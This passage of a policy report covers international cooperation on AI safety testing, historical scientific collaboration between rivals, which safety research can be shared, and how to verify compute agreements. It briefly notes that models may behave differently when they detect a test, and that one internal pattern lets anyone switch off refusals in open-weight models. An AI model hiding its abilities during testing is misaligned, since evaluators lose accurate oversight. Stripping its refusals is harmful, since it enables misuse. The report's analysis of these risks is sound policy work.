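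The institutes also need to use the same version of the model and record which company's servers they ran it on, because some companies run compressed copies that perform worse. They should state whether the safeguards were on. The network's guide also recommends that testers adjust their prompts on one group of tasks and report results from another, so that they don't tailor the prompts to the tasks they report on.

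The network recommends always scoring answers in the same way but letting prompts vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. In that case, the institutes should agree on how much effort each will spend, since the one that tries harder will probably find more of a model's dangerous abilities.

### Who writes the standards?

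The main global committee for AI standards is SC 42, run jointly by two standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and China participates fully. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, with an American secretariat and a chair who then worked for Huawei. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company can be certified even if its models would fail a test for dangerous abilities.

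The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes voluntary standards, and Chinese companies and institutes are active in it. One of its standards sets out steps for testing foundation models, from preparing the data to analysing and possibly publishing the results (CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*). Two laboratories that follow these steps could still get different results if they choose different test questions.

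The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards that support the AI Act. The first standard from their joint AI committee has been approved, and experts at the July 2026 policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised counted this as a success. China has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, but it has some indirect influence because they can adopt texts from ISO and the IEC. China's TC260 writes standards for domestic use, though some of its methods would work elsewhere.

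In July 2026, the Chinese state research institute CAICT launched a proposal to pool tests, called the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. According to Future Ethics (2026), the agenda of an ITU workshop there on 8 July included the joint development of evaluation systems.

The ITU is a sensible place for such an offer because both China and the United States belong to it. But there seems to be no public information on who has joined the initiative, which tests they would share or who could see the results. Until those details are published, the initiative is more an invitation than a programme. Western institutes could find out how serious it is by proposing one small joint test. CAICT's willingness to publish a result that embarrassed a Chinese company would be a good sign.

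### Could one country accept another's tests?

Under *mutual recognition*, each country accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. This already works for many electrical goods. Under a scheme run by the IEC, a manufacturer can test a kettle once and use the report in more than 50 countries, including China and the United States, although some ask for extra checks.

About 30 countries recognise each other's security certificates for computer products under an agreement called the Common Criteria, but usually only for the more basic levels of checking. China is not one of them. Frontier models are more like these security products than like household appliances such as kettles. Unlike a kettle, a model may also behave differently in testing than in ordinary use if it detects the test.

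Secrecy is one obstacle to sharing tests. Companies don't want foreign governments to examine unreleased models, and governments don't want to reveal what they know about a model's weaknesses. An American executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues explain that the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the country's standards institute only an advisory role. The United States may find it hard to share results from such a process, even with allies. Open-weight models are easier to cooperate on, because both countries already have the model and need to protect only their tests.

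Test questions can also leak. If a developer trains a model on them, its score improves but it may be no safer. According to AISI, the Canadian institute suggests that testers explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material and details of successful jailbreaks. Withholding this information protects the test but makes the result harder for a rival to check. Institutes could instead draw new tasks from a private pool for each test, though they would then need the larger samples in the example above.

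Political distrust is probably the hardest problem, because each government would suspect others of going easy on their own companies. Governments also disagree about what a model should refuse to do. A British regulator would have no use for a Chinese certificate that a model avoids "subversion", and might even count it against the model.

Countries can get around that disagreement by recognising each other's test results but making their own judgements about whether a model is safe enough. For example, American officials could accept a Chinese finding that a model helped with 12% of requests for malware, and then decide whether 12% was too high.

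Allies could probably share routine automated tests soon. China and Western countries would need to start with parallel testing, in which each side tests the same open-weight model under a shared protocol and can repeat the other's work. Each side could also check the other's competence by giving it a model with a planted fault and seeing whether it finds the fault.

Mandarin would be a good place to start joint testing with China. The network has tested models in Mandarin twice without a Chinese institute. In the agent exercise, both AI judges were stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin but more lenient in most other languages. Chinese testers could help find out whether the judges or the reviewers were wrong.

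## What do earlier scientific collaborations between rivals show?

Scientists from rival countries worked together on dangerous technology even in tense years of the Cold War. They reduced some dangers, but mostly where both governments already wanted the result, and political crises ended two of the most ambitious programmes. Cooperation was easiest when scientists could improve safety without giving away the underlying technology and when each side could see for itself what the other was doing, but AI only partly meets these conditions.

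### Pugwash and the test ban

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Stalin had died two years earlier, and American scientists had already drawn up an agenda for a conference with Soviet colleagues, according to *The early days of Pugwash*, a memoir by one of them in Physics Today. The first meeting was in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* puts the attendance at 22 scientists. They spoke for themselves rather than their governments, and exchanged arguments and technical ideas, not equipment or secrets. IDAIS, which is modeled on Pugwash, works in much the same way.

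Governments used scientists more directly in the summer of 1958, when experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could hide a nuclear test. Moscow threatened to boycott the meeting just before it began, according to TIME's *Down to Business*. The experts still agreed within eight weeks on a worldwide network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's power.

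*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the test-ban talks, titles its section on this result "An Agreed Report: A Hopeful Sign?" The doubt was justified, because new evidence soon called into question what the scientists had agreed on. American underground tests that autumn produced fainter signals than the experts had assumed, so explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes. American scientists then calculated that a bomb set off in a huge cavern would produce even fainter signals. Soviet negotiators saw the new findings as excuses for avoiding a treaty.

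The dispute moved on to inspections. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes and explosions without foreign staff. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections. In August 1963 the two governments and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect tests from outside each other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers kept testing underground and carried out most of their tests after signing it.

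Gardels calls Pugwash influential in achieving the 1963 treaty and several later ones. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* makes the more modest claim that it played "useful background roles". The unusual idea of sealed stations came up at Pugwash a few months before Khrushchev offered them, which is good evidence that Pugwash played some role. But Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel, so they may have been testing an idea their government already had. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout also pushed both leaders towards a treaty.

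Historians have trouble settling the question. An AI-generated abstract of Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists two of the reasons: the Pugwash meetings were private, and the organisation has no archive of its own. The organisers also wrote much of the early history themselves. Later scholars, including the contributors to Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, have paid more attention to politics and money. For example, Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* (2020) describes a 1960 public letter in which three Pugwash scientists stated how many conferences the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had paid for. One of them had long been suspicious of Eaton's unconventional activities.

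Scientists kept working on detecting nuclear tests after 1963, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits their advances with helping negotiators write two later treaties. The 1974 treaty limited the size of underground tests. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests but has not entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

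A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the concept, but not the design, in a public speech at the University of Michigan.

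In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, Jeffrey Ding compares decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals, and argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. Later safety devices were part of the warhead's design, so explaining them fully required engineers to work closely with the other side and might have revealed how the warhead worked. That kind of help requires experts who already know and trust each other.

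In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. He brought back a Chinese request for permissive action link (PAL) technology, which is designed to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The US Energy Department refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted. This account comes from *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997.

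The legal argument was weak, because the treaty forbids nuclear powers to hand over weapons or to help countries without them to make them. A lock is not a weapon, and China had been a nuclear power since 1964. The Clinton administration gave a better reason when it refused a similar request in the 1990s, which was the fear of revealing warhead designs. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the refusals protected American designs but did not keep locks from China, and Washington lost a chance to build trust.

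Much of the record is still classified, so historians rely on declassified papers and on recollections such as Agnew's, which he gave to an oral history project long after the event. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could check how well its locks worked, or how much American hints had helped in designing them.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case to AI. It suggests that Washington may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, and that contacts between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But it describes incident reporting and risk management procedures as a safer subject for cooperation than technical help. This is a sensible start, though procedures are of little use to a laboratory that lacks the technical means to follow them.

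### American laboratories in Russia

In 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to show that they could verify compliance with the 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016) reports that Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, thought the real benefit was getting to know the American physicists.

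Those acquaintances became important when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Russia inherited tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, over a million kilograms of material that could fuel them, and a nuclear workforce of about a million that it could hardly afford to pay. In February 1992, the directors of the American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, including two secret Russian cities that Soviet maps had left out.

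American and Russian scientists began with basic science, such as very strong magnetic fields and the properties of plutonium. Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart alone produced more than 400 papers and conference talks. Security work followed from 1993, as scientists looked for weak points at nuclear sites, designed equipment and improved the systems that guard and count nuclear material. The Russian navy eventually let Americans into places where it stored warheads, on condition that they told nobody outside their programme.

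Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, reports that none of the West's fears came true. Nobody stole or sold a Russian weapon, and losses of nuclear material were minimal. Cooperation was only one reason for this. Hecker, in *Nuclear cooperation essential*, gives much of the credit to the professionalism and patriotism of Russia's own nuclear workers. Roth thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be higher today without the joint work. This seems right, because better fences and records make theft harder whatever the workers' motives, but nobody can say how many thefts they prevented.

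The main source is *Doomed to Cooperate*, a book edited by Hecker that collects testimonies from more than 100 participants. It is detailed, but its contributors had reason to believe that their work mattered. It was going to be a joint book in English and Russian until Hecker's Russian colleagues told him in 2015 that political circumstances no longer allowed it. They planned a separate Russian edition with their own introductions.

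For years, the United States had cared most about security, while Russia wanted scientific exchange and help for its nuclear industry. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to let their weapons scientists meet. The United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy, Russia then cut off cooperation on nuclear security, and the programme ended. Twenty years of personal trust had helped the scientists work around their governments' differences, but they still needed their governments' permission to work together.

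### Why the same idea failed with China

Hecker's failed attempt to build a similar programme with China is the closest precedent for American-Chinese work on AI. After visiting China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, he recommended starting with scientific research to build trust. Washington instead limited the work to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material, and had officials from six agencies oversee it. Hecker complains that this broke the ties he had built with Chinese weapons scientists. The main achievement was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998 of ways to protect and track nuclear material.

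In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that Chinese spies had obtained secrets, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it advised the government not to end scientific contacts. The political reaction was too strong for that advice to prevail. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and China ended its contacts with the laboratories.

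Between 2003 and 2006, an attempt to restart the programme failed because the two sides could not agree on one sentence in a letter. The Chinese general in charge wanted the letter to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The accusations had also hurt the Chinese scientists, because much of the Chinese public believed that they had built their weapons with stolen secrets.

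Cooperation with China's civilian institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two countries also set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. Official work on nuclear security has since stopped, but in July 2026 NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, held unofficial talks at the training centre (NTI, 2026).

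On whether the contacts helped China build better weapons, Hecker criticises the Cox committee for overstating theft and notes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He directed the laboratory for much of that period, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also thinks Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, and says China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along American lines. Hecker offers this as evidence of Chinese ability, but a sceptic could answer that open exchange gave China knowledge of more lasting use than stolen designs.

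These visits were one source of such knowledge, as the sceptic says, but not the only one. Thousands of Chinese students learned how American research works by studying at American universities, and the United States published its general approach to maintaining weapons without testing them. The narrow security programme of the late 1990s taught Chinese institutes how to guard nuclear material, which benefited everyone.

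### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The disease still killed about two million people a year in 1967, when the WHO began an intensified campaign under an American, Donald Henderson. The two superpowers made different contributions:

- The Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived in hot climates.
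- The United States supplied money, staff and equipment, and ran a programme that vaccinated about 100 million people in 20 countries of West and Central Africa by 1970.

Countries where smallpox was still common did most of the eradication work and paid about two thirds of the roughly $300 million cost. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

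Eradication suited both governments. Neither had smallpox at home, but travellers could bring it back, so both had to keep vaccinating their own people. The vaccine was old and not secret, and sharing it gave neither side a military advantage. Success was also easy to measure, because smallpox causes a distinctive rash, has no animal host and leaves scars that investigators can count. Historians therefore have unusually solid evidence that the disease is gone. Leaders of the campaign, including Henderson and a Soviet colleague, wrote the WHO's official history, but that evidence doesn't depend on their account.

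Cooperation on eradicating smallpox did not extend to weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced the virus for military use after the WHO had eradicated the disease.

### The ozone treaty and the climate panel

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. They include chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, after negotiators let the Soviets finish factories already in their five-year plan. Every UN member state now belongs, and production of the chemicals it originally covered has almost ended. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

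Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels assess the science of ozone depletion, its environmental effects and the available substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years. Members can then tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without negotiating a new treaty. They cannot trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stays out loses customers and suppliers. A fund pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, and has approved more than $4 billion since 1991. China joined the treaty that year, after richer countries had agreed to create the fund.

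Scientists can also check a rival country's compliance without sending inspectors into its factories or requiring it to disclose secrets. In 2018, scientists using air samples reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. A year later, another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

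The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses research just as thoroughly. But it reports to governments that set their own national targets, have no common trade penalty and must usually agree by consensus. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. The IPCC also faces a harder problem, because a few dozen companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals and soon had substitutes, while whole economies run on fossil fuels. Still, the comparison suggests that a scientific panel has more effect when it reports to a body with the power to act. The UN's AI panel is closer to the IPCC in this respect, since its findings go to a Global Dialogue that can't make law.

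### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans countries from developing or possessing biological weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, and it accepted a treaty with no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

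The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors repeated this explanation to American scientists in the 1980s, some of whom found it plausible.

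The truth came out through defectors, President Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992, and an American-Russian team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most were downwind of the military site. The case shows the risk of relying on personal contact between scientists. The visitors may have been sincere, but they could only pass on what their government had let them know.

Alibek later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only when he toured former American weapons sites in 1991. If other Soviet officials thought the same, inspections might have shown Moscow that it had no American programme to match, as well as catching cheaters. But many of the same tanks and laboratories can make vaccines or weapons, so inspectors would have needed a great deal of access. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that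 it would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets.

### Would a shared laboratory help?

Some people propose a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded near Geneva in 1954. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Another possible model is ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. The project grew out of a proposal that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made to President Reagan in 1985.

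A shared laboratory spreads the cost of equipment that no member wants to buy alone. It also lets scientists from rival countries work side by side and see the same results. A shared AI laboratory could give safety researchers in universities and smaller countries computing power that only large companies have now.

A shared laboratory would not stop its members from racing at home. CERN never had to, because nobody was racing to build a private particle collider, and its founders were mostly allies. If governments wanted the shared laboratory to be the only place that trained frontier models, they would still have to check that nobody was training one elsewhere. They would also have to decide who could take a finished model home, a problem that a collider does not pose. Political disputes can disrupt a shared project, as when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in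 Ukraine. Shared projects are also slow. ITER's members once hoped to switch it on in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034.

### How does AI compare?

The famous cases are an unrepresentative sample because people write books about collaborations that worked or failed spectacularly, but seldom about proposals that officials quickly rejected. The Chinese request for locks is on record largely because Agnew talked about it. Ding's approach is better than most because he compares decisions to share with decisions to withhold. With only six cases, many explanations fit equally well. The table is useful for choosing questions to ask about AI, but not for estimating the odds that cooperation will succeed.

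| Case | Common threat | Could they share safety alone? | Could they check? | Who owned the technology? | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Fallout, nuclear war | Yes, detection methods | Yes, except underground | States | Slow |
| Nuclear locks | Unauthorised use | The idea, but not advanced designs | No | States | Slow |
| Laboratory work | Theft and accidents | Yes, guarding and counting material | Partly, through visits | States | Slow |
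| Smallpox | A disease both feared | Yes, the vaccine | Yes | Mostly states | Very slow |
| Ozone | Ultraviolet radiation | Yes, substitutes | Yes, from the air | Companies | Slow |
| Biological weapons | Weaker, since one side wanted the weapons | Hardly | No | States | Moderate |

The *common threat* is less evident for AI than it was for smallpox or ozone. Smallpox was visibly killing people, and British scientists had reported the ozone hole two years before the treaty. The worst AI dangers are still forecasts, and AI could also bring wealth and military power to whoever builds it. But governments sometimes act before a disaster, as the Americans and Russians did when they spent two decades guarding against nuclear theft. Criminal use of AI is the closest parallel to that threat, because neither the American nor the Chinese government gains from it.

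AI has some *separable safety technology*. Protecting a model's weights from theft is like guarding plutonium, because one country can teach another to do it without revealing how the model works. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is more like an advanced warhead lock, because the same method can make the model more useful to a company or an army.

The *ability to check* compliance seems to have mattered a great deal. The test ban covered only the tests that governments could detect, and the ban on biological weapons failed to restrain a state that expected to get away with cheating. AI falls somewhere between underground tests and germ laboratories in how easily it can be checked. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not what its computers are doing, and a finished model is easy to copy and hide. Open-weight models are an exception, since rivals can test them after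 release, much as scientists sampled the air for CFC-11. Checks also matter less when nobody gains by cheating. The United States could not inspect the locks on Soviet nuclear weapons but did not need to, because Moscow also wanted to control its own weapons.

AI differs from all the nuclear cases in who owns the technology. States owned the warheads and employed the scientists, so two governments could agree on a visit and carry it out. Private companies own most frontier models, and a government may need a law before it can make promises on their behalf. The ozone treaty shows that states can bind companies, and it helps that few companies build frontier AI. But chemical companies could make money from substitutes for the restricted chemicals, while an AI company that gives up a dangerous model may have nothing comparable to sell and will face competitors that still have theirs.

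On *speed of change*, AI is a harder case than any of the six. Five years passed between the Geneva experts' report and the test ban, and the bombs it covered worked in much the same way throughout. Hecker's team needed nearly four years to get from its first proposal on China to a one-week demonstration. In four years frontier AI goes through many generations of models, so an agreement that names particular abilities or amounts of computing power could be out of date before it takes effect. The most useful model is the ozone treaty, which has a standing body of experts and lets members tighten its limits by vote. But its regular assessments can be four years apart, which is far too slow for AI.

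## Which safety research can rivals safely share?

Research that makes an AI model safer can also make it more capable, reveal secrets or teach someone how to misuse it. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful ones, but also makes it a better product. To test whether a model could attack a power grid, researchers need realistic details of the grid, which sharing the test could reveal. A good set of test questions about biological weapons is partly a guide to what a weapon-maker needs to know.

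Most areas of safety research contain some parts that are harmless to share and others that are not, so it is more useful to ask which parts of a project to share than whether to cooperate on it.

### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working with a rival:

- The work could make the world's best models more capable, including at dangerous tasks.
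- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other important technology, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

The paper then assesses how serious each risk is in four areas: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems and the computers they run on. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents, and infrastructure means shared computers and software.

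| Area | More capable models | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

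Rivals can share verification research relatively safely because it can be limited to checking claims that both sides already know about. Confirming how much computing power went into a model, for example, does nothing to improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The main worry is that a rival could secretly build a flaw into a jointly designed check and use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such checks in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

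Protocols mostly organize existing knowledge, so sharing them reveals little. Evaluations are riskier to share because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve it. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' scores on many tests, and some developers now build it into their products.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and deliberately exclude the benefits of cooperation. Protocols look safest partly because negotiators can omit anything sensitive, but that may include what the other side most needs. Low risk is a good reason to start with an area, but not to limit cooperation to it.

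*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that unofficial talks can lead to "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which people accidentally reveal what their own side can do. For example, a researcher who asks detailed questions about containing an agent that copies itself may give away that their laboratory has one.

### Which topics interest both countries?

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for topics that matter to both countries. It compares 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' own rules, in the original languages. It codes the risks and governance approaches in each document, using categories adapted from an archive of AI rules, and rates the overlap as strong, moderate or weak.

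The two countries' documents overlapped strongly or moderately on several topics, including the reliability of AI systems, algorithmic transparency and the need to involve many groups in governance. They differed on biological tests and on interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings.

What an organisation writes in a policy document may differ from what it would discuss with a rival. The study dates from May 2025, and the difference over biology has probably narrowed since. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its tests for biological risks two months later, and prominent Chinese scientists signed the London statement on biological misuse in 2026. Siddiqui, who helped lead both 2025 studies, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so the studies are not independent support for cooperation.

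Newer proposals call for more cooperation on misuse. In August 2026 Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued that preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists offered the clearest chance of early cooperation. Xiao named cyberattacks and biology as the logical places to start, and thought the main obstacles were political rather than technical. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published by Singapore AISI, also lists shared safeguards against biological misuse among its priorities. It cites Bucknall and colleagues only in passing, for the point that competitors often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks.

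This can be reconciled with the 2025 ratings, even though biology and hacking involve some of the most sensitive information. The ratings concern the danger of sharing, while Xiao is mostly concerned with where the two countries' interests overlap. The countries can agree on procedures for dealing with misuse while keeping the dangerous details to themselves.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander have proposed that experts exchange testing protocols and practices for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, according to PYMNTS. They would keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. Red-teaming is riskier to discuss than testing protocols because a criminal can use a successful attack as easily as a tester can.

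### What to publish, what to exchange and what to keep

The next table shows how the four risks apply to five kinds of research. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability, and other people might judge some cases differently.

| Research | Publish | Share under an agreement | Keep national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report formats | Blank forms, definitions, levels of severity | Completed reports | Flaws nobody has fixed, secret ways of detecting attacks |
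| Evaluation methods | Scoring rules, statistics, general testing software | Results on dangerous abilities | Ways to bring out those abilities, details of real targets |
| Interpretability | Methods, most findings on open-weight models | Warnings that a method has failed on a closed model | Closed models' weights and design |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | General methods, rules for screening DNA orders | Danger thresholds, overall scores, harmless test questions | Hazardous questions, detailed filters, working jailbreaks |
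| Verification of computing use | Designs and software for checks | Chip counts, site visits, usage records | Model weights, training data, site security |

The United States and China could share a standard form for reporting AI incidents without revealing secrets, and it would be most useful if both adopted it before they needed it. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so they miss whatever companies keep quiet. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks to develop shared definitions and exchange information about incidents, modeled on long-running American-Chinese talks on safety at sea. They think such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides.

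Interpretability research is harder to classify, because researchers often can't tell in advance how someone will use a discovery. A method for detecting when a model is lying would help both countries, since neither gains if the other's models deceive their operators. But many open-weight models refuse harmful requests largely because of one pattern of internal activity, and anyone who can find that pattern can switch the refusals off. Most interpretability research is safe to publish, but findings like this deserve a check first.

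Safeguards against biological misuse have a similar problem. The Singapore Consensus recommends shared filters that remove weapons-related material from training data. The general technique is safe to publish, but someone could use a detailed list of what to remove, or software trained to recognise dangerous documents, to find that material. Countries could agree on how well a filter should work and then each build their own.

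### A worked case: comparing biological tests

Suppose two countries each have 200 secret questions for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither will show its questions to the other, but each wants to know whether the other's tests are any good.

Rivals could start by exchanging written descriptions of their testing methods: who writes the questions, which skills they test, how many attempts a model gets, how graders score the answers, and how well human experts do. They could then work together to write 200 stand-in questions that test the same skills, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed, using harmless material like baker's yeast.

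Both countries run the stand-in questions on the same open-weight model. The first country scores it at 62% and the second at 48%. Since the questions and the model are identical, a gap this large probably comes from how the countries run or grade the test. They can go through the answers together, because none of them is dangerous. Perhaps they find that the second country's graders give no credit for partly correct answers. After the graders change this rule, the model's score in the second country's test rises to 61%.

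Each country then tests the model at home on its secret questions and reports only whether it did worse than novices, better than experts or somewhere in between. If one country reports "better than experts" and the other "worse than novices", grading probably doesn't explain the difference, and the countries should compare what their questions cover. Without revealing any questions, they might find that one country has 60 on fixing failed experiments and the other only ten.

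The stand-in questions may not predict a model's performance on the real ones. A model could do well on questions about yeast and badly on questions about dangerous viruses, especially if its developer filtered its training data. Each country can check this itself by running both sets of questions on about ten models and comparing how the models rank on each. Testers should also record refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that refuses a question may be able to answer it if someone later removes its safeguards.

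This exchange would not catch a country that lied about its secret results. Before the test, each country could send the other a digital fingerprint of its question file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A trusted inspector who later saw the file could tell whether anyone had altered it. A sealed computing environment might eventually let one country's questions run on the other's closed model without either side seeing the other's material. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such environments can keep test questions private.

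### How could countries check an AI agreement?

Any limit on AI development would need checks on the chips that countries declare and a way to find chips they don't declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such checks. Most focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to declared data centres, because only a few factories are involved. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations, but no international register exists yet.

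Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could also help to verify its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause delays. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another device near the server could reply in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this technique as novel and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

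*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that ordinary inspections of data centres are already feasible and notes that people often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The agency combines records of nuclear material with visits, cameras, samples and satellite images. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing is not yet feasible. It would include surprise visits, destructive tests of chips and constant monitoring for deception.

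Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, so some researchers propose rerunning parts of a declared training run. Suppose a developer saves a copy of its model at 1,000 evenly spaced points during training. Inspectors choose 60 of the intervals between these points at random, repeat the training for each one and check whether they get nearly the same result. If the developer had lied about 5% of the intervals, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%, so the inspectors would catch the lie about 95% of the time, using 6% of the computing power of the original run.

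The inspectors would also have to account for chip time that the declared work didn't use. A data centre with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days available in 100 days. If its declared work adds up to only 900,000, the operator would need to show that the chips were idle for the other 100,000, because it could have used that time to train something else.

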